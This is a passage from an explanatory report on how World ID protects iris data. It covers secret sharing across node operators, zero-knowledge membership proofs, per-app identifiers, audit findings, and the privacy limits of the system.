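| Before May 2024 | Worldcoin Foundation | One, because the codes were whole |
| May 2024 | Probably two nodes, operators not named | Both |
| Second half of 2024 | Worldcoin, Tools for Humanity and a third operator still to be chosen | Any two of three |
| Since 2025 | Nethermind and three academic institutions | Two, if the published design still applies |

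The last row is uncertain because the published design has three nodes and Biometric Update lists four operators. Two universities have far less reason to collude than two arms of the same project, but they presumably run software that the project writes. Unless the operators check what they install, a malicious update could send shares from several nodes to one place, which would have the same effect as collusion.

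The nodes also need to be independent in practice. In 2024 they all ran on Amazon's cloud service, and the auditors advised spreading them across providers. That may slow them down, because the nodes exchange so much data that they work best close together.

### Making the shares on the phone

The project also planned to have users' phones make the shares. This would keep whole codes away from the servers, but it would also let a user who may want a second World ID control the splitting. The phone would therefore have to send each server a zero-knowledge proof that it derived the code from the iris image and split it correctly.

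Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists nine issues with these proofs, six of them critical. Three would each have let someone sign up repeatedly. In one of these, nothing forced the phone to use the same slope for every server. With the toy numbers, a cheat could send the first server 6, from a slope of 5, and the second server 15, from a slope of 7. The line through those points starts at 14 instead of 1, so the servers would check a false code, which would probably match nobody.

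Another flaw let a user prove that one code was genuine and then submit shares of a different, random one. The third came from slopes so large that they caused arithmetic errors. The auditors marked all nine issues as resolved on 7 March 2025, about two months before the launch of AMPC. But parts of the software that checks the proofs were still unfinished, and the auditors asked for another audit once it was complete.

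The developers left one suggestion about statistical attacks unresolved, citing earlier design decisions and performance. The values that the phone splits follow predictable patterns, and the auditors feared that a dishonest server might use these patterns to guess slopes and recover parts of a code, though they found no working attack. The worry seems overstated if every slope is random and used only once, because a single share then fits every secret equally well, whatever patterns the secrets follow. Poor randomness would make the risk more serious, and one of the nine issues was that the software reused a random value instead of generating new slopes.

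Even a correct uniqueness check can fail to stop duplicates if the system doesn't tie the result to the step that stores the record. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a person who passes the check with their real data but gets the system to store a blank record, so they can pass again later. Someone could also start two sign-ups at once, and both would correctly pass because neither was in the database yet.

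World ID's published design deals with part of this. The project describes storing the same shares it has just checked, and the system Bloemen and colleagues built compares people in the same batch with one another. Wang and colleagues did not audit the live service. They point out that a signed result proves where it came from, but not that the nodes computed it honestly.

### Are the shares anonymous?

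Sada's statement that only the user controls the data can't be true of the shares, which node operators keep so that they can check people who sign up later. The company argues that this doesn't matter because the shares are anonymous, and the "A" in AMPC stands for "anonymized". Preiwisch made the same case in 2024, saying the shares "by themselves cannot be related to an identified person".

The toy example supports him if we consider only one share. But the nodes together can recognise a returning person, which is the purpose of the uniqueness check, and two of them could rebuild the code. EU law treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. So the answer depends partly on whether regulators consider each operator separately or all of them together.

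In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, the project's lead regulator in the EU, ordered it to provide a deletion procedure that complies with EU data protection law. The project appealed and said it wanted the courts to clarify whether its technology meets the legal definition of anonymisation. Shortly before the decision, the project's own organisations were running two of the three nodes. The company has a stronger case with outside operators, because rebuilding a code would now require cooperation between institutions that have no obvious reason to attempt it.

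## Using World ID: zero-knowledge proofs and separate identifiers for each app

### Membership without a name

Once someone has passed the uniqueness check, ordinary use of World ID relies on a secret key, a long random number generated on the phone, and doesn't involve the iris. Worldcoin's *Zero-knowledge proofs*, a guide for developers, describes the scheme World ID used before version 4.0 came out in April 2026. The phone hashed the key to make a commitment, a value that anyone may see but nobody can turn back into the key. After a successful Orb visit, the project added the commitment to a public list on a blockchain.

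To prove membership, the phone had to show that its key matched one of the commitments without revealing which one. If it had revealed its own commitment, every app would have seen the same value, and the company could have traced that value to an eye. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who read the project's documentation and some of its code in August 2023, noted that the company's server stored each commitment next to the iris code.

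To keep such proofs small, the project arranged the list as a tree. It hashed the commitments in pairs, then hashed the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remained. Proving that a commitment is in the tree requires only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is 25 hashes for a list of 18 million people.

In slightly simplified symbols, with H for the hash function, the phone proves that it knows a key s and a path p such that:

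- c = H(s)
- p leads from c to the root R
- n = H(s, x)

c is the commitment, x is the app and the action, and n is the app-specific identifier. The app sees R, x and n, while s, c and p stay on the phone. The user proves that they hold the key to some commitment on the list and that they computed the identifier from that same key. Without the third condition, a dishonest user could make up a new identifier for every visit.

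The phone can also attach a message to the proof, such as a vote or the address for a payment, so someone who intercepts the proof can't reuse it with a different message.

### One ticket each

Suppose a ticket seller allows one ticket per person for a concert, and Ana wants two. The identifiers below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Ana's request | App and action | Identifier | Result |
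|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Ticket seller, concert | 7c2e | New, so the seller issues a ticket |
| Second ticket | Ticket seller, concert | 7c2e | Already used, so the seller refuses |
| Dating profile | Dating app, sign-up | b91d | New, so the app lets her in |

The second attempt fails because the same key, app and action always give the same identifier. Ana could create a new key, but the uniqueness check would keep its commitment off the list.

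If the two companies compare records, they find 7c2e and b91d. To learn that both came from one person, they would have to guess Ana's key, which is far too long to guess. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper on proving online that one is a person, describes the same pattern as a general method. The method depends on apps keeping their contexts separate. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy group at the Ethereum Foundation, warns that services can link their users if the context is too broad. For example, if the seller and the dating app shared one registration and one action, both would see 7c2e.

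### Sada's passport stamp, and a common mistake

Sada compared the Orb to an official stamping a passport and added that the "stamp says nothing about who you are". According to Abrams, he said it also reveals nothing about the biometrics, the wallet or the user's activity on the blockchain. He was right about the proof, which showed an app that someone on the list had sent it but contained nothing that identified a particular eye or wallet.

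Zero-knowledge proofs keep a person's *use* of World ID separate from their iris code, as a company FAQ distributed by Newsfile correctly says. People often credit the proofs with protecting the stored iris data as well, but the iris code was never part of the statement that the phone proved, so the proofs could not protect the stored codes. Secret sharing now protects them. Worldcoin's *World ID*, an introduction for developers, wrongly claims that the proofs prevent anyone, including the project's core contributors, from knowing a person's iris code.

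### Disposable identifiers

In 2026 Sada described the identifiers as disposable and said that only the phone has the full list. Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since July, also uses the phrase "disposable World ID". The word is accurate if it means that each purpose has a separate identifier, but not if it means that users can replace one, which would let Ana buy her second ticket.

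In the published code for World ID 4.0, *world_id_primitives* defines the identifier as a value derived from the user, the app and the action. The app should accept this value only once. For returning visitors, the app can repeatedly use a separate session ID.

Ajay Patel, who heads World ID at Tools for Humanity, said in February 2026 that the protocol has credential issuers, wallets called authenticators, and apps that accept proofs, called relying parties (Biometric Update, *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*). An issuer now signs a credential that the phone keeps, so Sada's stamp comparison fits better than it did in 2023. The public tree now lists accounts. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, one account can have several devices, and its owner can replace its keys.

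Replaceable keys rule out the old formula, since a new key would give Ana a new identifier and another ticket. World ID's *world-id-proof*, the code that creates the proofs, starts instead from the account's number in the tree, which stays the same. But account numbers are easy to guess. With a plain hash, any app could compute the identifiers of every account at every other app. The new version therefore adds a second secret, which a group of servers holds in shares. TACEO, the company that also worked on the uniqueness check, built the software for them. The process has five steps:

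1. The phone hashes the account number, app and action to a point on an elliptic curve, then multiplies the point by a random number to disguise it.
2. It sends the disguised point to the servers, with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid key for some account.
3. Each server multiplies the point by its share of the secret and replies.
4. The phone combines the replies, removes the random number and hashes the result to get the identifier.
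5. The phone sends the app the identifier and a second proof. This one shows that an issuer signed the credential, that the credential is still valid and that the identifier came from these steps.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why the disguise works. If the hashed value is 5 and the random number is 2, the phone multiplies them and sends 10. The servers multiply that by their secret number, 3, and return 30. The phone then divides by 2 to get 15, which is 3 × 5, without the servers ever seeing the 5 or the 15.

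Another reason for the change, according to TACEO, is that anyone who stole a user's key under the old scheme could recompute all of that person's past identifiers. Now the thief also needs a response from the servers, which require a request signed by the app. A thief working with an app might still get that app's identifiers until the owner replaced the key.

### Does only the phone know the list?

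Sada's claim is mostly right about the identifiers, though an account may now have more than one device. However, each request to the servers hides only the account and includes the app, the action and the time in readable form. The server also receives the user's IP address, unless a relay hides it. An operator could then list the apps that someone at that address uses, without knowing any of the identifiers.

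If enough operators combined their shares of the servers' secret, they could go through the account numbers, compute each account's identifier for any app and match users across apps. TACEO's *Distributed Nullifiers* says that attackers would also need the user's own secret. World's code doesn't seem to support this, because the identifier depends on the account number and the servers' secret, not on the user's key. A large quantum computer could make the same matching possible without collusion, because it could calculate the servers' secret from a value they publish.

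Under the new scheme, everyone's privacy depends on the servers instead of on each user's own key. This is probably a good trade for most people, because phones often get lost or hacked. But it makes the choice of server operators as important for privacy as it is for the uniqueness check.

### Green's assessment and the audits

Green began his review of the 2023 design convinced that the project was an excuse to build a valuable biometric database. After a few hours with the documents and code, his confidence in that had fallen to about 40%. He was reassured that the phone's keys didn't come from the iris, that no biometric data went onto the blockchain, and that a zero-knowledge proof separated a user's wallet from their commitment when they collected tokens. He also understood that the company did not receive wallet addresses at sign-up.

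He worried about the parts of the system around the proofs. Someone might match a commitment to a wallet just by comparing when each appeared on the blockchain. The servers that phones used to find their place in the tree might keep logs. He also thought the company would face pressure to let people recover lost wallets with their irises, which would make a stolen iris code much more dangerous. He had not checked everything, and he still would not have looked into an Orb, though he could not say exactly how doing so would hurt him.

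The worry about logs still applies. Worldcoin's main code repository, *world-id-protocol*, lists an indexer run by the World Foundation among the services for working with the protocol. If a phone asks this indexer for its account's path through the tree, the indexer's operator can infer which account is probably about to make a proof. Developers can run their own indexer instead. One of Green's reassurances has also weakened, because Tools for Humanity now says in its privacy policy that it processes the address of the wallet its app creates.

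Nethermind and Least Authority audited the original protocol's code in 2023. The closest thing to a public audit of the new proofs is Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026), which TACEO commissioned. The report doesn't mention World, but the two main circuits it covers, the programs that define what a proof must show, share their names with circuits in World's code. The auditors found four medium-severity and two low-severity issues, and TACEO fixed all six. Three of them affected an alternative method of creating the servers' keys, which the deployed system did not use.

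The auditors did not examine the verifier, the code that checks finished proofs. The designers had kept the circuits small by leaving several safety checks to the verifier, so the auditors had to assume that it performed them. They recommended a full review of the verifier.

### Proving age, nationality or a face

On 2 September 2026 World released ProveKit, an open-source toolkit for proving facts from identity documents, according to The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026). World ID had used it since April. The phone reads data signed by the issuing state from a passport's chip, and can then prove that the signature is valid and that the holder is over 18 without revealing the name or date of birth. World says this takes seconds on a typical phone and under 30 seconds on a cheap one. Least Authority audited the toolkit, according to The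 Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones*.

World designed ProveKit to withstand quantum computers, but this protection doesn't extend to the rest of World ID. World ID's *proof.rs* shows that the uniqueness proof still uses Groth16, an older proof system based on elliptic curves.

Proving facts such as nationality or age reveals more than proving uniqueness does. An anonymous proof of uniqueness could come from any of 18 million Orb users. If one user in a thousand has a certain nationality and a tenth of those are over 65, proving both facts narrows the candidates to 1,800. Answering a few more questions could identify the user, even if every answer is a perfect zero-knowledge proof.

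ProveKit lets an app ask for less than a passport scan but can't make it do so, and apps may have reasons to ask for more. Kim Hamilton Duffy, a decentralised identity specialist who spoke alongside Patel, worries about surveillance through widely used login systems and wants both legal and technical limits. Nick Almond and Andrew Bailey argue in Blockworks' *Worldcoin isn't as bad as it sounds* that authorities could require people to reveal everything or lose access.

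Unlike the anonymous proof, face matching on Zoom has to connect the credential to a visible person. Tools for Humanity says that the matching takes place on the user's device and that the company keeps only anonymised data.

### Other ways to recognise a user

Ana's two identifiers don't match, but the ticket seller and the dating app could still link her accounts if she gives both the same email address or if both see the same network address. If she pays both from one cryptocurrency wallet, they can also match her payments on a public blockchain, where the records are permanent.

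Tools for Humanity concedes that World ID does not stop apps from identifying people by the "other means historically used by online platforms", though it hopes to reduce tracking over time. The company itself collects users' network addresses and details about their phones, including which apps are installed. It says usernames are linked to its app, not to the World ID.

### Sold and borrowed World IDs

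The membership proof shows that someone controls a verified key, but not that they are the person who visited the Orb. Almond and Bailey wrote that World IDs were on sale for as little as $30. A scalper who bought a hundred IDs could claim a hundred tickets, each with a valid proof.

The company addresses this with face authentication, which checks a selfie against the Orb's pictures entirely on the phone. This should stop a thief, and it makes a purchased World ID harder to use if the buyer lives far from the seller. It does much less against a seller willing to take a selfie whenever the buyer needs one. Wang and colleagues propose building a fresh biometric match into the membership proof, but a cooperative seller could pass that too.

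Replaceable keys may also discourage account sales, because a buyer can't be sure of keeping an account if the seller can later recover it.
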